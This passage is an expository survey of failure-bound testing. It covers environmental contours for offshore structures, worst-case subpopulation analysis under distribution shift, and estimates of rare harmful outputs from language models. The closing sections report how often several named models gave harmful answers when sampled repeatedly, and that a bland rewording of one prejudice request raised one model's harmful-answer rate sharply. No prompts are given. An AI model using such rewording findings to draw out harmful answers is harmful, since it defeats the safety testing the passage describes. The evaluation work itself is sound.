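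The contour depends only on the sea, so engineers can draw it before settling the details of a design. With it, they also avoid simulating the structure in every kind of sea. The method is part of the recommended practice of DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore structures (Sande and Wind, 2023, *Minimal Convex Environmental Contours*).

### From wave records to a design check

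Engineers divide time into sea states, stretches of about three hours with roughly constant conditions. They describe each sea state by its significant wave height (about the average height of the highest third of the waves) and its typical wave period (the time between one wave and the next). The check has five steps.

1. Engineers fit a joint distribution to the records, often by fitting one distribution to wave height and another to the period at each height.
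2. They choose a target probability. If the structure should fail at most once in 50 years on average, the target for each three-hour sea state is 1/(50 × 365.25 × 8), or about 7 in a million.
3. They draw the contour for that target.
4. They calculate the structure's response, such as the force on its base, at a number of points on the contour.
5. If the structure can bear the largest of these responses, they take its probability of failure to be at most the target.

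Engineers most often draw the contour with the inverse first-order reliability method (IFORM), which converts the variables into independent standard normal ones. A wave height at its 90th percentile becomes 1.28, the 90th percentile of the standard normal distribution. They convert the wave period the same way, using its percentile among sea states of that height. The contour is a circle in the new coordinates, and the engineers convert it back into heights and periods. If the original variables are normal, the result is an ellipse of constant Mahalanobis distance.

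*Buffered environmental contours* (Dahl and Huseby, 2019) describes an alternative that needs no conversion. The engineer simulates many sea states from the fitted distribution. For each direction, the engineer finds the line perpendicular to that direction with the target share of sea states beyond it. The contour encloses the points on the near side of every line.

### Why convex failures give a bound

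Suppose two variables are independent and standard normal, and the target probability is 0.001. The 99.9th percentile is 3.09, so the contour is a circle of radius 3.09. Any line tangent to the circle has a probability of 0.001 beyond it, because the distribution is the same in every direction.

Suppose the failure region is convex and lies entirely outside the circle. Let P be the failing point nearest the centre, and draw a line through P perpendicular to the segment from the centre to P. If another failing point Q lay on the same side of this line as the centre, convexity would make every point between P and Q a failure. But the points just past P on the way to Q would be closer to the centre than P, which contradicts the choice of P. All failures therefore lie on or beyond the line. Since the line is at least 3.09 from the centre, the probability of failure is at most 0.001.

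The same argument works with any number of variables if a flat surface replaces the line. Convexity matters only because it ensures that all the failures lie beyond one such surface. Dahl and Huseby (2022), in *Environmental contours and optimal design*, prove the bound from this weaker condition, so it also holds for a failure region with holes or a ragged edge if the whole region lies beyond the surface.

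A convex failure region does not imply a convex pass set, or vice versa. If the transcriber fails exactly when noise is above 70 decibels and speed is above 180 words per minute, its failure region is convex but its pass set is not. If it passes everywhere inside a circle and fails everywhere outside, its pass set is convex but its failure region is not.

Both conditions hold only if a straight line separates the passes from the failures, or if every input passes or every input fails. Boundary testing works best in this case, because a failure region with a straight edge that reaches any point inside the circle must also cross the circle. A model that passes everywhere on the circle therefore also passes everywhere inside it, and its probability of failure is at most 0.001.

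### Failures on several sides

When the failure region is not convex, failures can lie outside the circle in several directions, and in the worst case the structure fails everywhere outside it. Two standard normal variables fall outside a circle of radius r with probability e^(−r²/2), which is 0.0084 for a radius of 3.09. The probability of failure can therefore be more than eight times the target even though the structure passes on and inside the contour.

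In engineering, the marginal exceedance probability is the probability that a point falls beyond a single line, and the total exceedance probability is the probability that it falls anywhere outside the contour. *Marginal and total exceedance probabilities of environmental contours* (Mackay and Haselsteiner, 2020) shows how the difference between the two grows with the number of variables. The paper's formulas give the figures in this table for a target probability of 0.001.

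| Variables | Inputs outside a contour of radius 3.09 | Radius that leaves 0.1 percent outside | Probability beyond one flat surface touching the larger contour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84% | 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 4.9% | 4.30 | 1 in 116,000 |
| 10 | 48% | 5.44 | 1 in 37 million |

With ten variables, each flat surface that touches the contour still has only 0.1 percent of inputs beyond it, but 48 percent of inputs lie outside the contour. A model that passes therefore has a failure probability of at most 0.1 percent if the failure region is convex, but the limit rises to 48 percent if nothing is known about the region's shape outside the contour.

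If the failures form k convex regions, all outside the contour, each region has a probability of at most 0.001, so the total probability of failure is at most k times 0.001. For a transcriber with five faults, each with a convex failure region, the bound is 0.5 percent. To use this bound, the tester has to know that there are no more than five faults.

### Contours based on total exceedance

The other solution is to enlarge the contour until only the target probability remains outside it. If the structure survives every condition inside it, its probability of failure is at most the target, whatever the shape of the failure region. One version uses a larger circle in the converted coordinates. Another uses the smallest region that contains the required probability, built by adding the most probable conditions first.

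The disadvantage is that the structure has to withstand much harsher conditions. Mackay and Haselsteiner calculate that a 50-year contour of the first type reaches a wave height that the sea exceeds only once in 635 years with two variables, and once in 10,950 years with four.

Mackay and Haselsteiner compared the two kinds of contour on invented structures whose true responses they could calculate. The first structure responded most strongly to waves of a particular period, which made its failure region convex. Its true 50-year response was 14.53 in the example's units. The two contours based on marginal exceedance gave 14.51 and 14.55, while the two based on total exceedance overestimated the response by 18 and 26 percent.

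The second structure responded strongly at two wave periods, so its failure region was not convex. The true response was 17.00, but the IFORM contour gave 16.57. If engineers built the structure to withstand exactly 16.57, its probability of failure would be 64 percent above the target.

In the third example, the variables were the height and direction of the waves. A structure with exactly enough strength in each direction to survive the conditions on the IFORM contour would fail in any sea state outside it. Its probability of failure was 9.2 times the target, close to the worst case for two variables. A structure with equal strength in every direction had only 1.2 times the target probability, because it was stronger than necessary in the directions with milder waves. These examples suggest that many designs exceed the target probability modestly, but that the excess is large when developers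 optimise a design to just pass at every point on the contour.

A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes each boundary test could produce the same situation. The adjustments may fix the model only on the tested inputs, leaving failures just outside the contour on every side.

### Failures inside the contour

So far, the failures have all been outside the contour, but passing every test on the boundary doesn't rule out failures inside it. For example, the failures could form a small disc around the centre, which is convex and touches no point on the circle. If the disc's radius is half a standard deviation, it contains 12 percent of all inputs (1 − e^(−0.125)), so a model could pass every boundary test and still fail 120 times as often as the target allows. Enlarging the contour doesn't help, because the disc would still be inside it.

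Convexity alone therefore isn't enough, and the tester also needs a reason to believe that any failures inside the boundary would extend to it. For many marine structures, that reason is physical. *On environmental contours for marine and coastal design* (Ross, Astrup and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of wave loads on fixed structures, where the largest loads typically come from the most severe seas. The paper stresses that engineers have to justify the assumption case by case, because no general physical reason supports it.

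Ross and colleagues also found a partial exception to this rule. They simulated the heave, or up-and-down motion, of a floating structure over many 100-year periods and recorded the sea state that produced the largest motion in each. Some of these sea states lay inside even the 20-year contour. Heave is partly random within a sea state, so a fairly mild sea occasionally produces the largest motion in a century. Still, the contour method underestimated a typical 100-year response by only 1 to 9 percent across their four examples.

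Standards allow for this randomness. According to Ross and colleagues, engineers following the Norwegian standard NORSOK N-003 find the worst sea state on the contour and work out the distribution of the largest response within it. They then use the 90th percentile of that distribution for ordinary strength checks and the 95th for accidental loads. Engineers can also enlarge the contour. But the correction needed depends on the structure and the response, so one that is large enough in one case may be too small in another.

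*Estimating Metocean Environments Associated with Extreme Structural Response* (Speers, Randell and colleagues, 2024) is more critical. Speers and colleagues calculated which combinations of wave height and steepness would produce the 1,000-year load on three simple structures in the North Sea. None of the IFORM contours they considered matched these conditions well for all three, because the dangerous conditions depend on the structure and the contour does not. They recommend simulating the sea and the structure together, which faster methods have made practical. If engineers use a contour, they recommend calibrating it for the type of structure, which requires the full simulation anyway.

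### Failures between the test points

Engineers test finitely many points on the contour, so a failure region can pass between them. With 12 evenly spaced points on the circle of radius 3.09, neighbouring points are 1.6 apart. Suppose a model fails in a band that is 1 wide, starts at a distance of 1 from the centre, and runs outward midway between two of the points. The band is convex and contains about 6 percent of all inputs, which is 60 times the target, yet the model passes all 12 tests.

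A failure region with a straight edge can't go undetected in this way. If it contains none of the 12 points, it also contains no part of the polygon joining them, so its edge is at least 2.98 from the centre and its probability is at most 0.14 percent. For such regions, 12 tests are therefore nearly as good as testing the whole circle.

This advantage disappears with more variables. With two variables, 12 points are enough to put every direction within 15 degrees of a test. With ten, the same coverage takes at least 1.4 million points, because each point covers only about 0.7 millionths of the directions.

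Engineers face a similar problem when drawing the contour, because they can calculate its required distance from the centre in only finitely many directions. Sande and Wind prove that enlarging the contour slightly makes it valid in every other direction. In two dimensions, the enlargement needed is inversely proportional to the number of directions calculated. This result is only about where the contour lies, so it doesn't show that the structure would survive at the untested points.

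### Searching the interior for the worst loss

Banks also test their portfolios against extreme conditions, but they don't have to rely on the boundary. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) defines plausible scenarios as all combinations of interest rates, exchange rates and other risk factors within a fixed Mahalanobis distance of the average. These scenarios fill an ellipsoid, and a computer searches all of it for the scenario with the largest expected loss, so the method can find a loss that peaks in the interior.

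The bank can do this because it has a formula for the value of its portfolio and can evaluate it with little computation. The developer of a transcriber has no formula for the error rate in terms of noise and speed. It can run the model on as many recordings as its budget allows, but it needs a correct transcript for each one, so its search could miss the worst case.

Earlier researchers had fixed the probability inside the ellipsoid instead of its radius. Breuer and colleagues object that the worst loss then depends on how many factors the analyst includes. In their example, two risk managers analyse the same bond portfolio, one with 150 factors and the other with 310, because the second describes interest rates in finer detail. Both choose an ellipsoid that contains 95 percent of the probability, but the second finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as large. With normally distributed factors,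 the radius has to grow by the same factor, from 13.4 to 18.8, to contain 95 percent of the probability.

If the ellipsoid's radius is fixed, adding factors that don't affect the portfolio leaves the maximum loss unchanged, but the ellipsoid contains less of the probability with each added factor. Similarly, the contour of radius 3.09 leaves 48 percent of the probability outside with ten variables. The choice between marginal and total exceedance therefore applies here too. If the loss is a weighted sum of the factors, a fixed radius limits the probability of a loss above that maximum, however many factors there are. For other losses, the only general limit is the probability of being outside the ellipsoid.

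Breuer and colleagues also prove that when a scenario fixes only one or two variables, the most plausible choice is to set the others to their expected values given the fixed ones. The transcriber company instead held the others at their medians. In the eleven-clip example, people in loud places spoke slowly, so a clip at 80 decibels has an expected speed of about 111 words per minute. The clip's Mahalanobis distance is 1.4 at that speed, but it would be 2.2 at the overall average of 150 words per minute, so the company would be testing a less plausible clip at the same noise level.

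### What a learned model would have to show

A developer would first need a joint distribution that is accurate far from the centre to claim a bound of this kind. Speers and colleagues fitted eight types of model to 2,462 storms from about 35 years of reconstructed North Sea weather, then drew 1,000-year contours from the best-fitting version of each type. All eight contours had plausible overall shapes, but they differed clearly at large wave heights, where there were few data. The contours from the three best models agreed fairly well.

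The developer can partly check the fit by counting the clips outside a contour. If the transcriber's log follows a two-variable model, about 8,400 of its million clips should lie outside the contour for a target of 0.001. A very different count would show that the model is wrong, but a model that is wrong in some directions could still give about the right count, since too many loud clips could offset too few fast ones.

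The developer would also need evidence about the shape of the failure region, and a model that passes all its tests provides none. The developer could temporarily lower the limit, for instance from 10 percent of words wrong to 5, and map the conditions where the model exceeds it. If the model exceeds the lower limit at two conditions but not at one between them, the region is not convex at that limit. Even a convex region at 5 percent would only suggest a convex one at 10. The region also has to be convex in the coordinates used to draw the contour. For IFORM these are the converted variables, and Mackay and Haselsteiner show that converting the same variables in a different order can produce a different contour.

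For the bound to hold, the measured variables would have to largely determine whether the model fails. Ross and colleagues recommend contours only when engineers know the dominant variables and random variation within a sea state has little influence. Two clips with the same noise and speed can differ in accent, vocabulary and microphone, so the transcriber may handle one and fail on the other. To average out some of this variation, the company could count a condition as failed when the error rate over 50 clips exceeds 10 percent. The bound would then apply to conditions, so individual clips in a passing condition could still fail.

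Finally, the developer would have to rule out failures inside the contour. Physics often helps the engineer here, but neural networks can fail in the middle of a range while passing at both ends. Without an assumption about shape, the most the developer can say is that

probability of failure ≤ probability of failing inside the contour + probability of being outside it.

Suppose the contour leaves 0.1 percent of inputs outside. By the rule of three, about 3,000 passes on random inputs inside the contour limit the probability of a failure there to 0.1 percent. Counting every input outside as a failure raises the limit to 0.2 percent. About 1,500 passes on clips drawn at random from the whole distribution would give the same limit without a contour. If the developer could show that a straight line separates passes from failures in two known variables, 12 boundary tests would give a limit of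 0.14 percent, which would otherwise take about 2,100 random passes.

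## Worst-case performance when the distribution shifts

Random tests and contours bound the failure rate only for inputs from the measured distribution, and next quarter's clips may differ from those in the transcriber company's log. Such a difference between measured and deployed inputs is called a distribution shift. Premise 5 excludes one kind of shift by requiring deployed inputs to stay within the measured range.

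### Changed proportions and new inputs

Some shifts change only how often the measured inputs occur. If the company wins more workshop customers, loud clips become more common, but its log already has plenty of them. Other shifts bring inputs that the log doesn't contain, such as two-hour recordings from a new hospital.

Premise 5 allows the proportions of inputs to change. A model that passes on every input in the measured range will still pass after such a change, but a low failure rate can rise. Suppose all of a model's failures occur in one kind of clip, which makes up 1 percent of the log. The failure rate is at most 1 percent, but it could reach 20 percent if that kind of clip grew to a fifth of the traffic, even with every clip still in the measured range.

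A company that knows the new proportions can calculate the new rate from its old results. Let P(x) be the measured share of input x, Q(x) its new share, and ℓ(x) the model's loss on it, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The new average loss is

Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · ℓ(x).

This calculation is called importance weighting because it weights each old result by Q(x)/P(x). *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) sets out the two assumptions it needs. The first is overlap, meaning any input that can occur under Q can also occur under P. Otherwise the ratio would divide by zero. The second is that the model's average loss on a given kind of input is the same before and after the shift.

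Overlap is stricter than premise 5. A log of office and workshop recordings may have no clip with both 60 decibels and 150 words per minute, even though each value lies inside its measured range. Importance weighting can't cover such a clip, though the premises about the shape of failures still could.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides shifts between training and deployment into four kinds. Three change only proportions. With a spurious correlation, a feature such as the background of a photograph is associated with the right answer in the training data but not in use. With attribute imbalance or class imbalance, certain features or certain answers are much rarer in training than in use. The fourth kind, attribute generalization, involves features that were absent from the training data.

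### From extreme inputs to extreme subpopulations

Often the company can't predict how its mix of clips will change. It can instead ask how high the error rate could go under any change up to a stated size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, express the size as a share α of the measured population. They consider every subpopulation Q for which

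P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a at least α,

where Q′ is the rest of the population. This is equivalent to requiring Q(x) ≤ P(x)/α for every input, the form that *Contextures* (2025) uses. With α = 0.2, no kind of clip can become more than five times as common as it is in the log.

The worst average loss over all these subpopulations is

W_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(1 − t) dt.

Here Z is the set of variables that define the groups, such as noise and speed. The conditional risk μ(Z) is the model's average loss on inputs with given values of Z, and q(1 − t) is the (1 − t) quantile of μ(Z), the level of risk that at most a share t of inputs exceed. Integrating from t = 0 to α covers the riskiest share α of inputs, and dividing by α gives their average risk. No other mix has a higher average loss, because each group can grow by a factor of at most 1/α. The worst mix enlarges the riskiest group by the full factor,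 then the next riskiest, until the shares add up to one. In finance, this average is called the conditional value at risk.

Suppose the transcriber's clips fall into four groups, and the company judges each clip separately as a pass or a failure.

| Group | Share of clips (percent) | Noise (decibels) | Speed (words per minute) | Error rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | 50 | 45 | 160 | 2 |
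| Workshops | 30 | 80 | 110 | 4 |
| Sales calls | 15 | 50 | 210 | 10 |
| Cafés | 5 | 60 | 150 | 30 |

The average error rate is 5.2 percent. The worst half of the population is the cafés, sales calls and workshops, which average (5 × 30 + 15 × 10 + 30 × 4)/50 = 8.4 percent. The worst fifth is the cafés and sales calls, which average 15 percent, and the worst twentieth is the cafés alone, at 30 percent.

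A tester can also set a limit on the loss and find the smallest α that meets it. Li and colleagues call this value, α*, a certificate of robustness. In the example, a limit of 10 percent gives an α* of about 0.37, so any subpopulation that makes up at least 37 percent of the clips meets the limit. A smaller α* would be a stronger guarantee.

The café clips fall inside both measured ranges, away from the ends. The workshop clips are the loudest and slowest, the office clips the quietest, and the sales calls the fastest, so a tester who took only the ends of both ranges would test every group except the cafés, the worst one. In other cases, models do worst at the extremes. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, trained a model to predict deaths in hospital from patient records. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing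 and 1 is perfect ranking, it scored 0.73 for both the youngest and oldest adults and 0.89 for those aged 30 to 44. The estimate for the youngest group was imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 0.64 to 0.80.

The result also depends on which variables define the groups. Suppose the company records only noise and speed, and a tenth of the office clips have the same values as the café clips. These office clips make up 5 percent of the log and have an error rate of 2 percent. The company can't separate them from the café clips, so it measures a combined error rate for the worst twentieth of 16 percent instead of 30. If it also recorded the number of voices, it could separate the café clips and find their higher error rate.

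### Estimating the worst case

The log doesn't contain μ(Z), because it records one result for each clip, not the average for clips of its kind. Using the worst twentieth of individual results instead would be a mistake. Since 5.2 percent of clips fail, those results are all failures, which would put the worst-case error rate at 100 percent.

To solve this, Li and colleagues split the data and train a second model on one part to predict the loss from Z. In the other part, they find the share α of inputs with the highest predicted losses, average those predictions, and correct the average using the actual losses. The result is roughly the average actual loss of the selected inputs. They repeat this with each part in turn and average the estimates. They prove that, under certain conditions, the final estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n inputs, even if the second model's error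 shrinks more slowly.

However, if the second model doesn't predict that the café clips are risky, the tester selects other clips, whose average loss can't be higher than that of the true worst group. Poor predictions therefore tend to make the model under test look safer than it is.

In one application, Li and colleagues predicted doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Using data on 4,788 patients, they compared linear regression with three other methods. Linear regression did about as well as the others even on the worst 5 percent of patients, which supports using the simplest method. But for all four methods, the loss on that 5 percent was up to six times the average. They chose 5 percent because it was the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

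Their other application was classifying satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. They computed the worst-case loss of four image models on images taken up to 2013, then tested the models on images from 2016 to 2018. The models are old now, but the comparison shows how the method works.

| Model | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, to 2013 (percent) | Accuracy, 2016–2018 (percent) | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 (percent) |
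|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 61 | 56 | 38 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 61 | 53 | 33 |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 59 | 51 | 31 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61 | 53 | 31 |

A developer choosing by average loss on the earlier images would have picked DenseNet IRM, while one choosing by worst-case loss on those images would have picked CLIP WiSE-FT. CLIP WiSE-FT was the most accurate of the four models on the later images, both overall and in Africa, the region where all four did worst. Region is a categorical variable, so a search for extreme values would not have singled out Africa.

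This supports the method, but one dataset and four models are not much evidence. Also, Li and colleagues had included the winning model because earlier work had found it robust, so they already had reason to expect it to do well.

### Holding some variables fixed

A search for the subpopulation on which a model performs worst can find one that will never occur. If a hospital starts ordering more blood tests, the ages of its patients don't change, but an unrestricted search may select mostly patients of an unusual age. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the tester specify which variables' distributions must stay fixed and which may change. For each combination of values of the fixed variables, the method selects the same share of cases, taking those with the highest expected loss, so the fixed variables have the same distribution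 in the selected group as among all cases.

One study tested this on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using a held-out sample of 10,000 emergency patients from one hospital. The test held demographics and disease status fixed and let the ordering of laboratory tests vary. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered tests for 23 percent of them, compared with 11 percent at the first. In the first hospital's data, the ordering rate reached 23 percent in the worst 39 percent of cases. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for those cases and well within its 95 percent confidence interval.

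This is an unusually direct check because the prediction came from one hospital and the result from another. But it is a single comparison, between hospitals chosen because they differed in the variable under study. Li and colleagues also dispute the theory behind the estimator, arguing that the proof contains an error and that the method does not remove bias as claimed. If they are right, the confidence interval may be wrong, but the accuracy measured at the second hospital doesn't depend on the proof.

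Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the method may underestimate the worst case for very small groups unless the dataset is large. The second model may smooth out a rare group's high losses, just as it could miss the cafés.

### Worst by which measure

Which distribution shift is worst depends on the loss being measured. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, illustrate this with an emergency room that has too few treatments for everyone. Some patients almost never need the treatment, but their outcomes are hard to predict. Others have outcomes that are easier to predict, but they vary a lot in how much they need the treatment. The shift that most harms accuracy brings in more of the first group, which hardly affects the decision about whom to treat because those patients don't compete for the treatment. More patients from the second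 group would make that decision harder, even though the model is more accurate on them.

Ren and colleagues measured the difference with US census data. In one task, a model predicted who had a low income, and a decision maker gave a limited number of benefits to the people most likely to qualify. They searched for the shift that most reduced accuracy, then for the one that most harmed the allocation. The first shift harmed the allocation only 14 percent as much as the second. A tester who checked only accuracy would have thought the system far more robust than it was. The transcriber company could make the same mistake if its hospital customers used transcripts to find urgent messages, because a wrong drug name would matter more than many wrong filler words.

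Worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the predefined group where it does worst, has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 patients are ill. One model flags 8 patients, 7 of whom are ill. It correctly classifies 70 percent of the ill patients and 99 percent of the healthy ones, so its worst-group accuracy is 70 percent and its precision is 88 percent. A second model flags 30 patients, 9 of whom are ill. It correctly classifies 90 percent of the ill patients and 77 percent of the healthy ones, so its worst-group accuracy is higher, at 77 percent, but its precision is only 30 percent. A hospital that ranked the models by worst-group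 accuracy would choose the second, which raises 21 false alarms compared with 1 for the first.

Giving a weak group more weight in training may not fix the weakness. Yang and colleagues found consistent gains for spurious correlations and class imbalance, little gain for attribute imbalance, and none for attributes absent from the training data. Pfohl and colleagues found that, on patient records, training for the worst group rarely beat ordinary training, and they suggest collecting more or better data instead. *Contextures* cites a large study with a similar result on most real datasets. Researchers have since tried worst-case reweighting when training small language models, as in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025).

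### Language models

Evaluators have begun to report tail averages for language models too. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave eleven models 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability, and a formula combined the scores into one number that starts near zero and rises with harm. *SHARP* reports each model's average over all prompts and over the worst 5 percent, or about 45 prompts. Results for five of the models were as follows.

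| Model | Average harm score | Average over the worst 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages conceal large differences in the tail. Their figures support this only weakly. All eleven models rank in the same order by tail score as by average, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro change places, and their tail scores differ by only 8 percent. The tail averages do show that the bad cases are worse than average by a factor of about eleven for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four for Llama 3.1 405B.

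Each prompt here is its own group and has only one answer, so an unlucky answer can put a prompt into the worst 5 percent, just as single failures would inflate the transcriber's worst twentieth. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, though the judges did not know which model had written an answer. Abhishek and colleagues say the scores are for comparing models and do not estimate real-world harm.

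Grouping by subject matter avoids the problem with single prompts. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examines whether a benchmark's overall score represents performance across its subdomains. But groups of texts can also differ in ways no list of subjects captures.

Lin and colleagues address this gap. A method that adjusts for a shift in text works with a numerical summary of each text, and two kinds of information are missing from it. Some were never in the text, such as who wrote it, and some were in the text but got lost in the summary. If either kind changes between testing and deployment, the adjusted estimate may be too optimistic. Lin and colleagues bound the resulting error by

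ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

From the data, the tester can estimate σ, the typical error in predicting the loss from the summary, and ν, which grows as the adjustment weights the old results more unevenly. The other factors depend on the missing variables. C_Y represents how much these variables would help predict the loss, C_D represents how much they would change the weights, and ρ represents how strongly the changes in predicted loss and weights are correlated.

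Suppose a chat model's adjusted failure rate is 6 percent, σ is 0.24 and ν is 1.5. If the three unknown factors multiply to 0.1, the true rate could be as high as 6 + 3.6 = 9.6 percent. If they multiply to 0.2, it could be as high as 13.2 percent. If the limit is 10 percent, whether the model passes depends on a number the tester can't measure. Lin and colleagues suggest comparing with observed data to judge which values are plausible, which assumes that the missing variables are no more important than the ones used for comparison. They report that training against the worst-case bound improved performance on shifted data compared with standard adjustment methods.

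### Inputs outside the measured distribution

Reweighting the log provides no information about inputs missing from it. If P(x) is zero, the condition Q(x) ≤ P(x)/α makes Q(x) zero too, for any α. The worst-case subpopulation is therefore always drawn from the inputs already measured. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of using emergency-department data to judge how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

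The same limit applies to estimates of rare failures, such as those in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which hold for a stated reference distribution of prompts.

Suppose the new hospital's two-hour recordings come to make up 10 percent of the transcriber's traffic, and the other clips keep their average error rate of 5.2 percent. The overall rate is then between 4.7 percent (0.9 × 5.2), if every hospital recording passes, and 14.7 percent, if every one fails. The log can't narrow this range, even if we assume that longer clips are always harder. Under that assumption, a failure at 40 minutes would imply a failure at two hours, but the transcriber could pass at 40 minutes and still fail at two hours.

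### Monitoring, re-measurement and margins

One reply is to monitor incoming inputs and handle unfamiliar ones differently. The company could reject clips longer than 40 minutes, send them to a human transcriber, or cut them into shorter pieces. This makes premise 5 true for clip length, just as the age form makes it true for age by rejecting values outside its range.

Monitoring also detects changed proportions with little work, since counting clips doesn't require correct transcripts. If the log records the number of voices, the company can count the café clips, and it expects about 50 in a random sample of 1,000, give or take 7. If their share doubled, it would see about 100 and could recalculate its average error rate. If the additional café clips replaced only office clips, the new rate would be 6.6 percent.

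But monitoring detects a shift only if it changes something the monitor records. A second language or a new kind of microphone might leave noise, speed and length unchanged. As Lin and colleagues describe, a monitor that uses a numerical summary of each text can miss whatever the summary leaves out. Adding hundreds of variables would cause almost constant alarms, because nearly every new input would then lie outside the convex hull of the old ones. The company also needs a safe way to handle flagged inputs. A human transcriber is a reasonable fallback for a long recording, but there may be no time to hand over control of a car on a motorway.

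The company could also measure again at intervals, adding new clips to the log and testing the model on them. This works only if inputs change slowly compared with the interval. If the hospital signs up the day after a quarterly measurement, its recordings go untested for three months. A chat model's users may change what they ask even faster. Measuring again also requires correct answers for the new inputs, and getting those answers costs money.

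A new log can also leave out people who gave up on the product, like the factory workers in the first example. If the café users leave, the average error rate in the next log falls from 5.2 to 3.9 percent, although the model hasn't changed. To avoid mistaking this for an improvement, the company would have to track who leaves or survey people who don't use the product.

A third reply is to test beyond the measured range. The loudest logged clip is at 85 decibels, so the company could test at 95. If failures increase monotonically with noise, a model that passes at 95 will also pass at every lower level, including levels no user has recorded. This assumes that the test clips are realistic, that future noise stays under 95 decibels, and that the new inputs differ in noise and not in something the company never measured.

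This margin has a more general version. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that some measures of distance between distributions, including the Wasserstein distance, allow the new distribution to contain inputs that the old one lacked, though the calculations are harder. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change to the inputs that would turn one distribution into the other. For example, if every clip became 5 decibels louder, the distance would be 5 decibels.

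Suppose the error rate depends only on noise and never changes by more than 0.3 percentage points per decibel. A shift of 5 decibels could then add at most 1.5 points to the average error rate, even if some of the new clips were noisier than any in the log. But the limit of 0.3 has to hold above 85 decibels too, where the company has no data, and a noise filter that switched on at 90 could make the error rate change faster than that. To check the limit, the company would have to record and transcribe noisier clips, and it would still have to guess how noisy its users' recordings will become.

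## Forecasting rare failures from the worst observed cases

Premise 6 requires, among other things, that a model that passes on an input would pass again on the same input later. Language models often break this condition because they write an answer by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token and picking one at random according to those probabilities. The same query can therefore get a good answer today and a bad one tomorrow, even if the inputs have not shifted.

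Suppose a chat model gives a harmful answer to a certain query one time in 1,000. A tester who sends the query once has a 99.9 percent chance of recording a pass. If users send it 1,000 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

### Elicitation probability

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same query and finding the fraction that show the behaviour. A query that has never produced a failure can still have an elicitation probability well above zero.

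Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models without trying to get around the safety training. For each request, they generated one answer by choosing the most probable token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

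| Model | Harmful in the single answer (percent of requests) | Harmful at least once in 10,000 samples (percent of requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The judge's mistakes may account for some of the second column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63 percent of requests at least once. Olmo's 17.9 percent suggests the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

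The extreme case is now the query with the highest elicitation probability. Unlike percentiles or Mahalanobis distance, this measure depends on the model's output, so the extreme query can change with every new version of the model. It also doesn't have to look unusual. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading prejudice, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully about once in eight million times, compared with 28 percent of the time for the worst of the 25 rewordings. Both versions were short, plain questions, so measuring length or vocabulary would have given a tester no reason to choose one over the other.

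### Extreme value theory

A tester may be able to measure elicitation probabilities for only a thousand queries, while users send millions. The highest probability in deployment will then probably exceed any measured in the test. Estimating by how much requires an assumption about the tail, the upper end of the distribution of these probabilities across queries.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. According to its central theorem, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three shapes as the number of draws grows. The Gumbel shape arises when the tail falls off roughly exponentially. The other two arise mostly for heavier tails and for tails that end at a fixed limit, respectively.

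In an exponential tail, the share of inputs above a given score falls by the same factor with each additional unit of score. Each tenfold increase in the number of draws therefore raises the typical highest score by the same amount. A plot of the top scores against the logarithm of the number of draws is close to a straight line, which the tester can extend to larger numbers of draws.

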